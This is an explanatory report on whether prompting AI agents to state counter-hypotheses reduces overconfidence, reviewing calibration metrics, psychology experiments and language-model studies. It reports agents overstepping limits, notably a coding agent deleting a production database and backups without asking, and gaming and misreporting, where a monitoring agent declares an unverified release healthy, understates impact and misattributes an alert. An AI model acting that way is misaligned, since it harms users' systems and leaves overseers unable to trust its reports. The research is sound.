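# Does prompting AI agents to generate counter-hypotheses reduce overconfident action?

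## Overconfidence, counter-hypothesis prompts and how their effect is measured

A counter-hypothesis prompt is an instruction to state alternatives to the answer one currently favours, or reasons against it, before committing to that answer. In 1980, the psychologists Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had volunteers write down reasons against their own answers. Researchers and developers now put such instructions into the prompts of AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. They hope that an agent that first states how it might be wrong will check more often and do less damage, since its tools can turn a wrong guess into a wrong action.

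Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the two models, describes one such guess. A user had just launched a change to a live system and asked the model, working as an agent, to monitor it. About six minutes in, the agent searched for one error name, found a count of zero and reported that the release looked healthy. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. In fact, 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names, which its search could not match. After the incident came to light, the agent first estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was around a million. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live, and withdrew that claim only after the user objected.

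Anthropic looked for recurring problems in 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model, and 41 of them fell into the same group as this episode, in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Claude did the sorting, so the count is rough. Anthropic chose its examples partly for their severity, so this episode is probably worse than most of the others in its group.

"The release is healthy" was the agent's focal hypothesis, meaning the explanation or answer that a person or model currently favours. Having one becomes a problem when the agent stops looking for others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) calls this anchoring bias and includes it among 16 reasoning failures of models that trace faults in cloud software. According to *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), settling early on one interpretation can be harmless, and is premature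 only when it prevents a useful revision. A premature commitment doesn't crash the run, and the steps can be consistent with each other even when the first interpretation is wrong. Later steps may even reinforce the early decision, a pattern that *DeepRewind* (2026) reports from earlier work on language models and agents. Unlike a chatbot's wrong guess, which produces one wrong answer, an agent's wrong guess also determines which logs it reads next.

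It is hard to test whether asking for counter-hypotheses breaks this pattern, because an agent can respond to the prompt in several ways. It can state lower confidence, match its confidence more closely to whether it is right, or act better. Evidence of one of these changes doesn't establish the others.

### Confidence and action

Stated confidence is the probability that a person or model gives, when asked, of being right or succeeding. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the share of cases that turn out right. Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% of the answers right.

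Nobody asked the monitoring agent for a probability, and its tone is a poor substitute for one. Anthropic noticed that its later model Claude Opus 5 sometimes "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". Agreement across repeated runs is another candidate signal of confidence. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* measures this agreement inside the model by running the same input several times with some randomness, taking the model's internal state at the end of a given step, and computing the average similarity between pairs of runs. High similarity suggests that the model has settled on an interpretation by that step, but not that the interpretation is correct, since a confidently wrong agent can be as consistent across runs as a correct one.

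An overconfident action is one that an agent takes because it overestimates the chance of success, when checking, asking or stopping would have been better. In a well-known recent case, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. Notebookcheck reported that the agent, without asking, deleted the production database and every backup in nine seconds. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes less dramatic cases, in which agents take the first feasible option without listing the others, or carry out an irreversible step on the one item a user has confirmed without checking whether other items in the same request still need attention.

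The word "because" makes that definition hard to apply. An agent that deletes a database may have overrated its own understanding, or it may never have formed an estimate, and its later account is weak evidence of which happened. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai* quotes the PocketOS agent as saying "I guessed instead of verifying", but the agent wrote this when the founder demanded an explanation, and a model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

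One way around the problem is to score behaviour directly. In a test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, a user asks for the exact command to run a tool that the model has not seen in training. In one version, the model cannot look up the command and should admit that it does not know it, which Mythos 5 did perfectly. In the other version, the model has tools to look it up, and the user quotes a subtly incorrect command from a teammate. The older Claude Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, whereas Mythos 5 was more likely to run the wrong command and correct itself afterwards. Anthropic calls its tests of this kind "toy" evaluations, and this one did not involve a counter-hypothesis prompt. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model that admits ignorance will also check before it acts.

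### Forms of the prompt

Counter-hypothesis prompts come in several forms. The sample wordings below show how the user might have put each one to the monitoring agent before accepting the verdict "healthy".

| Form | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Reasons against the answer | "Give two reasons why this release may not be healthy." |
| Rival explanations | "What else could explain a zero count for this error, and what would you expect to see in each case?" |
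| Fault-finding | "Find the mistakes in this status report, then estimate the chance that it is correct." |
| Imagined failure | "It is tomorrow and the release has caused an outage. What went wrong?" |
| Listing what is unknown | "What have you not looked at that could change your verdict?" |

Asking for a reason against an answer is different from asking for a rival explanation. A reason against an answer doesn't have to suggest another one. For example, "I have only six minutes of data" is a reason to doubt the answer "healthy", but it doesn't offer an alternative. A rival explanation does, and if it comes with a prediction, the agent can test it. For example, one search would confirm or refute the rival explanation "The errors are appearing under other names".

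Adversarial review here means asking a model to find faults in a finished piece of work before it estimates whether the work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents reviewing code a version that begins "Your job is to find problems: edge cases, failure modes, gaps." Imagined failure, often called a premortem, suits plans that nobody has carried out yet. It tells the agent to assume the plan has failed and asks only for the cause, so the agent cannot answer by repeating that the plan looks sound.

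An agent prompted to list what is unknown has to identify missing information, but it doesn't have to consider reasons its answer might be wrong. Michael and colleagues cite psychological research by Walters and colleagues (2017) for this prompt, and by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) for the prompt that requests reasons one might be wrong. The difference matters when comparing experiments, because a result for one wording may not apply to another.

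### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that claims made at 70% are right 70% of the time. To put numbers on it, let $p_i$ be the stated confidence in case $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the case turns out right and 0 if it does not, and let $n$ be the number of cases. Then

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

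In this formula, overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half its answers and 50% in the other half, and 70% of the answers in each half are right. Its overconfidence is zero by this formula, although neither confidence level matches the 70% accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation. It is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success across confidence bands. One sorts the cases into $M$ bands, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and computes

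$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| ,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in band $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ their mean stated confidence. Lower is better. The model in the last paragraph has an ECE of 0.20.

The Brier score works case by case and needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

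$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Again lower is better. Because of the squaring, one claim at 95% that turns out false costs far more than several mild misjudgements.

None of these formulas isolates the thing a user often most wants to know, namely which of several pieces of work to trust. That is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

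$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}}) .$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 means that every success is rated higher than every failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a model that rates its successes at 3% and its failures at 2% has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

### Uniform and selective shifts

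Suppose an agent writes ten patches (small changes to a program) and gives each an 80% chance of working, but only three work. Each success adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the Brier sum and each failure adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The total is 4.60, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten patches, is 0.46. A counter-hypothesis prompt could lower the agent's ratings in two ways.

| Ratings | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
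|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80% | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| All ten at 60% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Three successes at 80%, seven failures at 50% | +0.29 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 1.0 |

Lowering everything to 60% is a uniform shift, in which confidence falls by the same amount for right and wrong answers and so gives no new information about which are wrong. Lowering only the failures is an extreme case of a selective shift, in which confidence falls further for wrong answers than for right ones. Overconfidence is almost the same after both, at +0.30 for the uniform shift and +0.29 for the selective one. ECE is lower, and so better, after the uniform shift, because the selective shift leaves the agent underrating its successes by 20 points and overrating its failures by 50. Yet only the selective shift would help someone with time to inspect seven patches, because its ratings show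 which patches failed.

A uniform shift also requires no extra prompt, since anyone who knows that the agent tends to overrate itself can subtract 20 points from each rating. Subtracting 50 would do better, giving ten ratings of 30% with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, the lowest possible when all ten ratings are the same. The selective shift has a lower Brier score, 0.19, even though its ratings are still badly calibrated.

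Researchers can tell a uniform shift from a selective one by comparing the average fall in confidence among successes with the average fall among failures, as Kaddour and colleagues did for coding agents. In the example, the uniform shift lowers confidence by 20 points in both groups, while the selective shift lowers it by 0 points among successes and 30 among failures. In real data the two falls will seldom be exactly equal, and with only three successes, a single odd rating can create or hide a difference.

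A prompt can also lower confidence in the wrong cases. If it had lowered confidence only on the three successes, to 50%, overconfidence would have dropped from +0.50 to +0.41, an apparent improvement, but the Brier score would have risen to 0.52 and AUROC would have fallen to zero. A drop in overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has improved an agent's judgement, and an experiment that reports only that drop can't distinguish between the three readings.

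### From a prompt to a changed action

Even a perfectly selective shift only changes numbers. For the prompt to prevent an overconfident action, four links have to hold, and the monitoring case suggests how each could fail.

The agent must first produce a good alternative, one that is specific, plausible and easy to check, such as "the errors may have other names." "There may be edge cases" would satisfy the wording of most counter-hypothesis prompts but give the agent nothing to look for. Even a long list of sensible alternatives can leave out the true explanation.

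The agent's confidence must then change in the right cases. An agent might become more doubtful about every release, whether sound or faulty, or name the right rival hypothesis and carry on as before. Riddell and colleagues list anchoring separately from the failure to revise a claim that later evidence contradicts, so an agent could overcome one problem and still have the other. The agent doesn't need to state its confidence as a number, as long as it treats the verdict as open.

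Doubt must then lead the agent to seek better evidence, meaning evidence that would look different if the focal hypothesis were false. Searching again for the same error name would have returned zero whether the release was healthy or the errors had other names. Counting all errors since the launch would have distinguished these two cases. But an agent may run that count because it was told to check, not because it considered alternatives. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it includes a comparison group that is told to check but isn't asked for alternatives.

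Finally, the action has to change, and whether it does depends largely on the rule that connects confidence to action. In the ten-patch example, an agent that submits anything it rates above 55% still submits all ten patches after the uniform shift from 80% to 60%, including the seven broken ones. With a 70% threshold, the same shift leads it to submit none, so the three working patches are held back too. After the selective shift, the agent submits only the three working patches under either rule.

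## What listing contrary reasons does to human judgement

Psychologists asked people to argue against their own answers decades before anyone prompted a language model to do it. Almost all of their experiments end when the participant writes down a probability or a judgement, so they provide evidence about whether a contrary reason changes confidence, but much less about whether it changes an action.

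### Reasons for and against

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) examines why people are overconfident. One possibility is that people sense quite accurately how much they know but state probabilities that are too high. Feedback should correct that, and it did help in a training study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Almost all of the improvement came after the first of 11 rounds, probably because the trainees had just learned to lower their probabilities. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content, which suggested that people also use evidence poorly. Someone who leans towards an answer may search memory for support and overlook evidence against it. If so, making people write down the contrary evidence should help even without feedback.

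In Experiment 1, 73 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. Each volunteer answered ten questions this way. For ten more, before choosing, they filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They spent about three minutes on each question. The results below cover the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

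| Measure | Ordinary questions | With the table of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean stated confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | +9.1 points | +2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Calibration score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Confidence, overconfidence, the Brier score and the calibration score all fell by statistically significant amounts, but the rise in accuracy was not significant. (Later authors sometimes give the second accuracy figure as 69.7%, but that is the mean confidence.) Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, of which 4.0 came from higher accuracy and 2.3 from lower confidence. If the rise in accuracy was real, the table of reasons worked mainly by helping people get more answers right.

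The last two rows of the table come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score. With $\bar{y}$ for the overall share correct and the same confidence bands as in the formula for ECE,

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 - \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m-\bar{y})^2 .$$

The middle term is the calibration score, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps. The final term, resolution, is large when people are right much more often on their high-confidence answers than on their low-confidence ones. The formula subtracts it, so higher is better. Lowering confidence by the same number of points on every answer does not change resolution, so resolution is a hint about whether a shift was uniform or selective. It doubled in this experiment, which accounts for about a quarter of the improvement in the Brier score, but the increase was not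 statistically significant.

In Experiment 1, everyone did the reasons task second, so practice could have helped, and the task took more work, which could have made people take the questions more seriously. Experiment 2 addressed both problems. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 on which they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

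| Group | Share correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting reason (66 people) | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | +9.8 → +9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason (55 people) | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | +7.4 → +5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each (68 people) | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | +6.7 → +5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration didn't drift over successive sets of questions, so practice doesn't explain why listing contrary reasons improved it. Effort doesn't explain it either, because people who wrote a supporting reason also did extra work but were no better calibrated. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted.

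Only the contradicting reason brought a significant improvement, and only in the calibration score. Confidence itself fell by less than one point. The task was also hard. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with those people included.

If writing a contradicting reason helps and writing a supporting reason does nothing, writing one of each should help, but the improvement in the group that did this was not significant. In this group, the contradicting reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and often just qualified it or cast doubt on it, which may explain the result. Koriat and colleagues also tested whether people needed to list reasons before choosing, as participants had in Experiment 1. They had 44 more people write a reason for each option and then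 choose, and again found no improvement.

"Helped" and "failed" overstate the difference between these groups, though. The calibration score fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote both kinds. Only the first group's fall was statistically significant, but Koriat and colleagues compared each group only with its own results on ordinary questions, never with the other group. The follow-up with 44 people makes it likelier that asking for both sides is less effective. It is not strong enough evidence to rely on heavily, but asking for "pros and cons" does have the poorer record.

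### The puzzle of the ignored reasons

Koriat and colleagues then used the tables from Experiment 1 to examine which reasons people had relied on. They had usable strength ratings from 62 people, who gave about three reasons per question. Confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and of 0.39 with the strength of the first reason against the rejected one. People also wrote down and rated contrary evidence, but its strength was essentially unrelated to their confidence. The correlation was −0.02 for the first reason against the chosen answer and 0.00 for the first reason for the rejected one.

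Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give contrary reasons helps because it lowers a person's confidence in general, while the person still ranks individual answers by the evidence in their favour. This is close to what this report calls a uniform shift. If they are right, the content of a contrary reason hardly matters.

This account may be incomplete. People in Experiment 1 listed their reasons before they chose, and a very strong reason against one option would often have led them to choose the other, so the cases in which contrary evidence mattered most may be missing from the correlation. Confidence also fell unevenly, with people using 50% more often and 100% less often but changing little in between. A uniform shift would not have raised accuracy or resolution, and both rose, though not by enough to rule out chance. The data can't settle this because each person answered different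 questions with and without the table, so we can't tell how far confidence in a given wrong answer would have fallen.

### Why not just ask people to be fair?

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found in two experiments that getting people to consider the opposite corrected bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first experiment studied biased assimilation, the tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue by whether it agrees with what one already thinks. The second studied how people test their impressions of someone's personality, where they tend to look for signs that the impression is right. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility.

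A wish to please the experimenter, though common among participants, is a poor explanation for the benefit of considering the opposite. Telling participants to be unbiased makes the wanted result more obvious than telling them to consider the opposite, yet it had less effect. Koriat and colleagues cite a similar finding by Fischhoff about hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to believe, once they know an outcome, that it was predictable all along. Urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them briefly explain how an event that never happened could have come about reduced it greatly.

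Lord and colleagues measured bias, not calibration, so their result gives the technique broader support but doesn't add to the evidence on confidence. The same is true of research on anchoring in the psychologists' narrower sense, where a number someone has just heard shifts their own estimate towards it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts in a real-world setting list arguments against a number they had been given, and the number then influenced their estimates less.

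An experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth comes closer to what an agent does when it investigates a fault. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, participants read a police file and named a suspect halfway through, and practically all of them named the obvious person. The second half of the file revealed a stronger suspect, but they still tended to stay with their first choice. In another experiment, O'Brien and Ellsworth reduced this bias by asking participants to say why their suspect might be innocent. The Innocence Project (2017), which works to free wrongly convicted people, credits O'Brien with this remedy in a conference poster on tunnel vision, but adds that most studies in the field demonstrate the problem and few measure a solution.

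### Which alternatives work

People who explain how something could happen come to think it more likely, even when they know the event is hypothetical. In a 1977 study by Ross and colleagues, participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later, for example, commit suicide. They then rated that outcome as more probable than it had seemed before. This explanation bias is a fair model of how confidence in a focal hypothesis grows, since an agent does the same exercise when it writes a paragraph on why the release is healthy.

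The usual remedy is to have people explain the opposite outcome as well. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether the second explanation has to be of the opposite outcome, and what effect it has. Most earlier experiments had used events with only two outcomes, where several quite different mental processes would lead to the same judgement, so Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two. In their example, a pupil from special education joins an ordinary class, and the pupil's school performance may improve, stay the same or get worse. They set out three accounts of what happens when someone explains one outcome and then another.

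| Account | What the person does | Predicted judgement | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | Averages the two outcomes explained | Between those two outcomes | High |
| Uncertainty | Gets confused and marks the middle of the scale | The midpoint, whichever outcomes were explained | Low |
| Simulation | Sees that the event is less predictable than it seemed, and imagines further outcomes | The outcome that is easiest to imagine | High |

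If the uncertainty account were right, counter-hypothesis prompts would be less useful, because people would retreat to the middle of the scale without learning anything about the case. Hirt and Markman's results favoured the simulation account. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it was not the opposite of the original one, and participants went on to consider further alternatives unprompted. In their third study, how much an alternative reduced the bias depended on how plausible participants found it. A prompt may therefore work by restarting a search that had stopped too early, in which case even a wrong alternative could help if it is plausible enough to be taken seriously.

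Whether people need such a restart may depend on the direction of their reasoning. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, medical professionals and undergraduates overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. This suggests that a reminder to consider alternatives should help more with "Will this patch work?" than with "Why did this test fail?" But O'Brien and Ellsworth's participants were reasoning back from a crime to its culprit and still fixated on one suspect, perhaps because they had already named one.

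### Listing what is unknown

All of these methods have people re-examine evidence they already have. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns* (2017), argue that people are also overconfident because they ignore evidence they lack. In their first study, 134 students listed their reasons for being more or less sure of an answer and later rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). Students whose reasons were more about missing information were less overconfident, by about 3.8 percentage points for each step on the scale. How strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer over its rival did not predict overconfidence. The link between missing information and lower overconfidence is only a correlation, and people who already feel unsure may mention more unknowns.

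Walters and colleagues then tested a prompt based on this idea against the older one. In Study 2, 254 people answered eight hard questions with four options each. One group received no prompt. A second wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, and a third listed two pieces of missing information that would help settle the question, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" for a question about car engines. In Study 3, 250 people answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts. The questions came at random from nine subjects.

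| Study and prompt | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | +23.5 |
| Study 2, alternatives | 61.4% | 44.2% | +17.2 |
| Study 2, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | +15.5 |
| Study 3, alternatives | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | +4.5 → +3.4 |
| Study 3, unknowns | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | +5.5 → +0.8 |

Walters and colleagues found that listing unknowns lowered confidence more than listing alternatives did, clearly in Study 3 but just short of significance in Study 2. Only listing unknowns significantly reduced overconfidence, and it did so in both studies. But the difference in overconfidence between the two prompts was not significant in either study, so the evidence that listing unknowns works better is stronger for confidence than for calibration.

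Study 2 also repeats a pattern from Koriat's Experiment 1. Listing alternatives did not change confidence but raised the share of right answers by 6.6 points, so overconfidence fell only because people answered better. Walters and colleagues believe that some people thought about an option they had rejected, rightly saw that it was stronger, and switched to it. Study 3 showed no gain in accuracy. If the gain in Study 2 is real, a user who cares about getting the right answer should prefer the prompt that lowered confidence less.

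The two prompts plausibly differ because a reason for a rival option supports that option, while a missing fact could favour any of them. A person who considers a reason for a rival either switches to it or dismisses it, and is confident again in both cases. Noticing a missing fact should instead move confidence towards the level of pure ignorance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If nothing important is missing, confidence should not change.

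That reasoning implies that the prompt should lower confidence only where it is too high, which Walters and colleagues tested in Study 3. In the four topics where people were normally overconfident, including the calories in food and atomic weights, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. In the other five, such as state populations and distances from Kansas City, overconfidence moved from −2.6 to −3.9 points, which was not a significant change. They used a split sample to assign topics to the two groups, so that a topic with high overconfidence by chance wouldn't seem to improve just by returning to normal. Listing alternatives had no significant effect in either group.

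This is the closest result in the human literature to a selective shift, but the difference in effect between the two groups of topics narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The result also shows selectivity only between topics. If people become less sure about calories than about state populations, a reader can learn which topics to distrust, but not whether confidence fell further for wrong answers about calories than for right ones.

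The prompt also cannot help people list an unknown if they lack the background knowledge to recognise it. Walters and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Iraq had nuclear weapons in 2003. The prompt can remind an analyst who knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium to ask whether Iraq has any, but a layperson who has never heard of enrichment cannot list it as missing, however the request is worded. Likewise, the monitoring agent in Anthropic's incident could have listed "errors under other names" as an unknown only if it had information that the same fault could appear under several names.

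### When contrary reasons change nothing, or backfire

General-knowledge questions are limited as evidence because people have little stake in the answers. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) studied 481 American lawyers, who had a stake in being right. Each lawyer picked a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, stated the minimum result they would count as a win, and gave the probability of achieving it. Before giving that probability, 212 of the lawyers had to say why they might fall short. The lawyers achieved their minimum goal in about 57% of cases. Mean confidence was 64.3% both for those who gave reasons first and for those who did not.

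Lawyers cited weak facts, unpredictable juries, poor witnesses and unattractive clients, though only 3.2% of them gave the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved as their first reason. Eighteen in the reasons group declined to give a reason. Most of the lawyers could therefore produce a decent contrary reason, but doing so made no difference to the estimate they wrote next.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest several reasons why the exercise failed with lawyers. Lawyers may start from the result they want and adjust too little, or overestimate their influence on the outcome. Earlier experiments succeeded in getting better judgements by having people consider the weaknesses of their own side, but they used simulated cases assigned by the experimenters, and people may be more attached to real ones. Allwood and Granhag also found in 1996 that arguments against the chosen answer did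 not affect calibration. In 2000, Newby-Clark and colleagues found that writing pessimistic scenarios, an exercise similar to imagining that a plan has failed, did not reduce people's optimism about their own plans.

Given the size of the groups and the spread of the estimates, the experiment with lawyers could easily have missed a fall in confidence of two or three points. The original experiments by Koriat and colleagues found falls of 2.3 and 0.9 points. The lawyers' result therefore rules out a large effect on professionals with a stake in the outcome, but not an effect that small.

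*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for more contrary reasons can make hindsight bias worse. In the paper's second experiment, 79 students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of the students learned who had won, then estimated the probability they would have given that outcome had they not known it. Before estimating, some listed two ways the other side could have won, and others had to list ten.

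Students who didn't know the outcome put its probability at 48.3%, while those who knew it said 58.2%, which is the ordinary hindsight bias. Among students who knew the outcome, those who listed two alternatives gave an estimate of 54.3%, and those who listed ten gave 68.0%, well above the 58.2% from students who listed none. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, listing more alternatives had also increased the bias. Students put the chance that the losing side could have won at 44.7% after listing two ways it could have happened, and at 24.1% after listing ten. Only the harm from listing ten is secure, because the difference between listing two and listing none was not statistically significant, although the usual summary is that two alternatives help and ten do harm.

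Sanna and colleagues attribute the harm to how difficult the task felt. Students who had to list ten alternatives rated the task as hard (a median of 6 on a 7-point scale, against 3 for two alternatives), and the harder a student found it, the more inevitable the outcome seemed. They apparently reasoned that if other outcomes were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. A simpler possible explanation is that the later alternatives were worse and made the list unconvincing, but earlier work by Schwarz and colleagues counts against that. People rated themselves as *less* assertive after recalling 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six, and the pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty on distracting background music. Sanna and colleagues didn't check for this reversal in hindsight judgements, and they had only about 20 students in each group.

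These findings don't establish a safe number of alternatives. Koriat's volunteers became better calibrated even though they were told to give every reason they could find, but they stopped at about three per question. The harm seems to come from a quota that forces people to continue after they have run out of reasons.

### Training people to avoid bias

Practice might help more than a single prompt. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, all of them students. Pooling the 41 studies with suitable data, they found an improvement over control groups of g = 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means the average trained student did better than roughly 60% of untrained ones. They rated the risk of bias as high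 or unclear in every trial, and saw some signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

The trials behind this figure, which will often be quoted as the effect of "debiasing", taught students about a bias and tested them for it afterwards. They did not test the effect of an instruction given at the moment of judgement. The trials covered many biases and methods, and most of the measured gains were on the tasks the teaching targeted. Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the teaching changes decisions outside the classroom.

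The results for individual biases are more relevant to contrary reasons than the average is. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an essay about the review by members of its team, describes confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes, as "almost impossible to budge through education". Students understood it and went on doing it. Overconfidence responded well to training that included good feedback. That fits the study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which one round of feedback produced nearly all the improvement, and it suggests that confidence is easier to correct than the search for evidence behind it. Longer teaching may achieve more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026) reports that a semester-long course reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, with effects lasting up to 16 months, though a semester of practice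 is very different from one line in a prompt.

### What could carry over to a language model

Neglected evidence is the explanation for these results with the clearest counterpart in a language model. A model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what is already there, so an answer stated early can steer the rest towards supporting it. A request for contrary reasons adds different material, which the model can use when it states its confidence or revises its answer. Hirt and Markman's restarted search could work in the same way.

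People have an advantage here, however, because they find it hard to think of contrary reasons. Eleven of Koriat's 66 volunteers mostly failed to write one, and 18 lawyers refused to. If right answers are harder to argue against than wrong ones, that difficulty is evidence that an answer is right. A language model will almost always produce a fluent objection on request. If its objections to right answers seem as good as its objections to wrong ones, its confidence would fall by the same amount for both.

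Sanna and colleagues describe felt difficulty as an experience, and their result gives no reason to expect that experience in a model. The backfire could still occur in a model because of weak alternatives, which seem a less likely cause in people. A model told to list ten alternatives will produce ten, but the last few may be weak, and having them in the text could make the original answer look stronger by comparison. An experimenter could test this by varying the quality of the alternatives while keeping their number fixed.

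The human evidence transfers worst to models on the question of effort. Koriat and colleagues could rule out effort as the reason that listing contrary reasons helped, because writing a supporting reason didn't help their volunteers. But a model does more computation when it writes more text before answering, which can improve the answer whatever the text is about. An experiment that compares a counter-hypothesis prompt with no prompt therefore can't show that the contrary content mattered. It needs a group that writes a supporting reason of similar length, as Koriat's did. It also needs a group given a version of Lord and colleagues' instruction to be fair and unbiased, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model may report lower confidence simply because a request for objections implies that the user expects some doubt.

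## Asking a model for rival answers before it states its confidence

The simplest test of a counter-hypothesis prompt is a single question answered without tools, because a change in the model's confidence can't come from something it looked up. Writing down rival answers can lead the model to state a different confidence, or the user can collect a separate rating for each rival and calculate a new number from the ratings. Researchers have tried both, and the calculation has generally worked better.

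### Several guesses instead of one

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tests a prompt inspired by psychological experiments on considering the opposite. This top-k prompt asks a model for its k best guesses and the probability that each is right. The guess with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that probability as its stated confidence. The paper compares one, two and four guesses on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives ECE for one guess, then for four.

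| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses improved calibration for every model. On TriviaQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated, calibration changed little, and it got slightly worse for GPT-4 and Claude 1. A prompt that lowered confidence everywhere would produce the same pattern, because it would help where confidence was too high and make it too low where it was about right.

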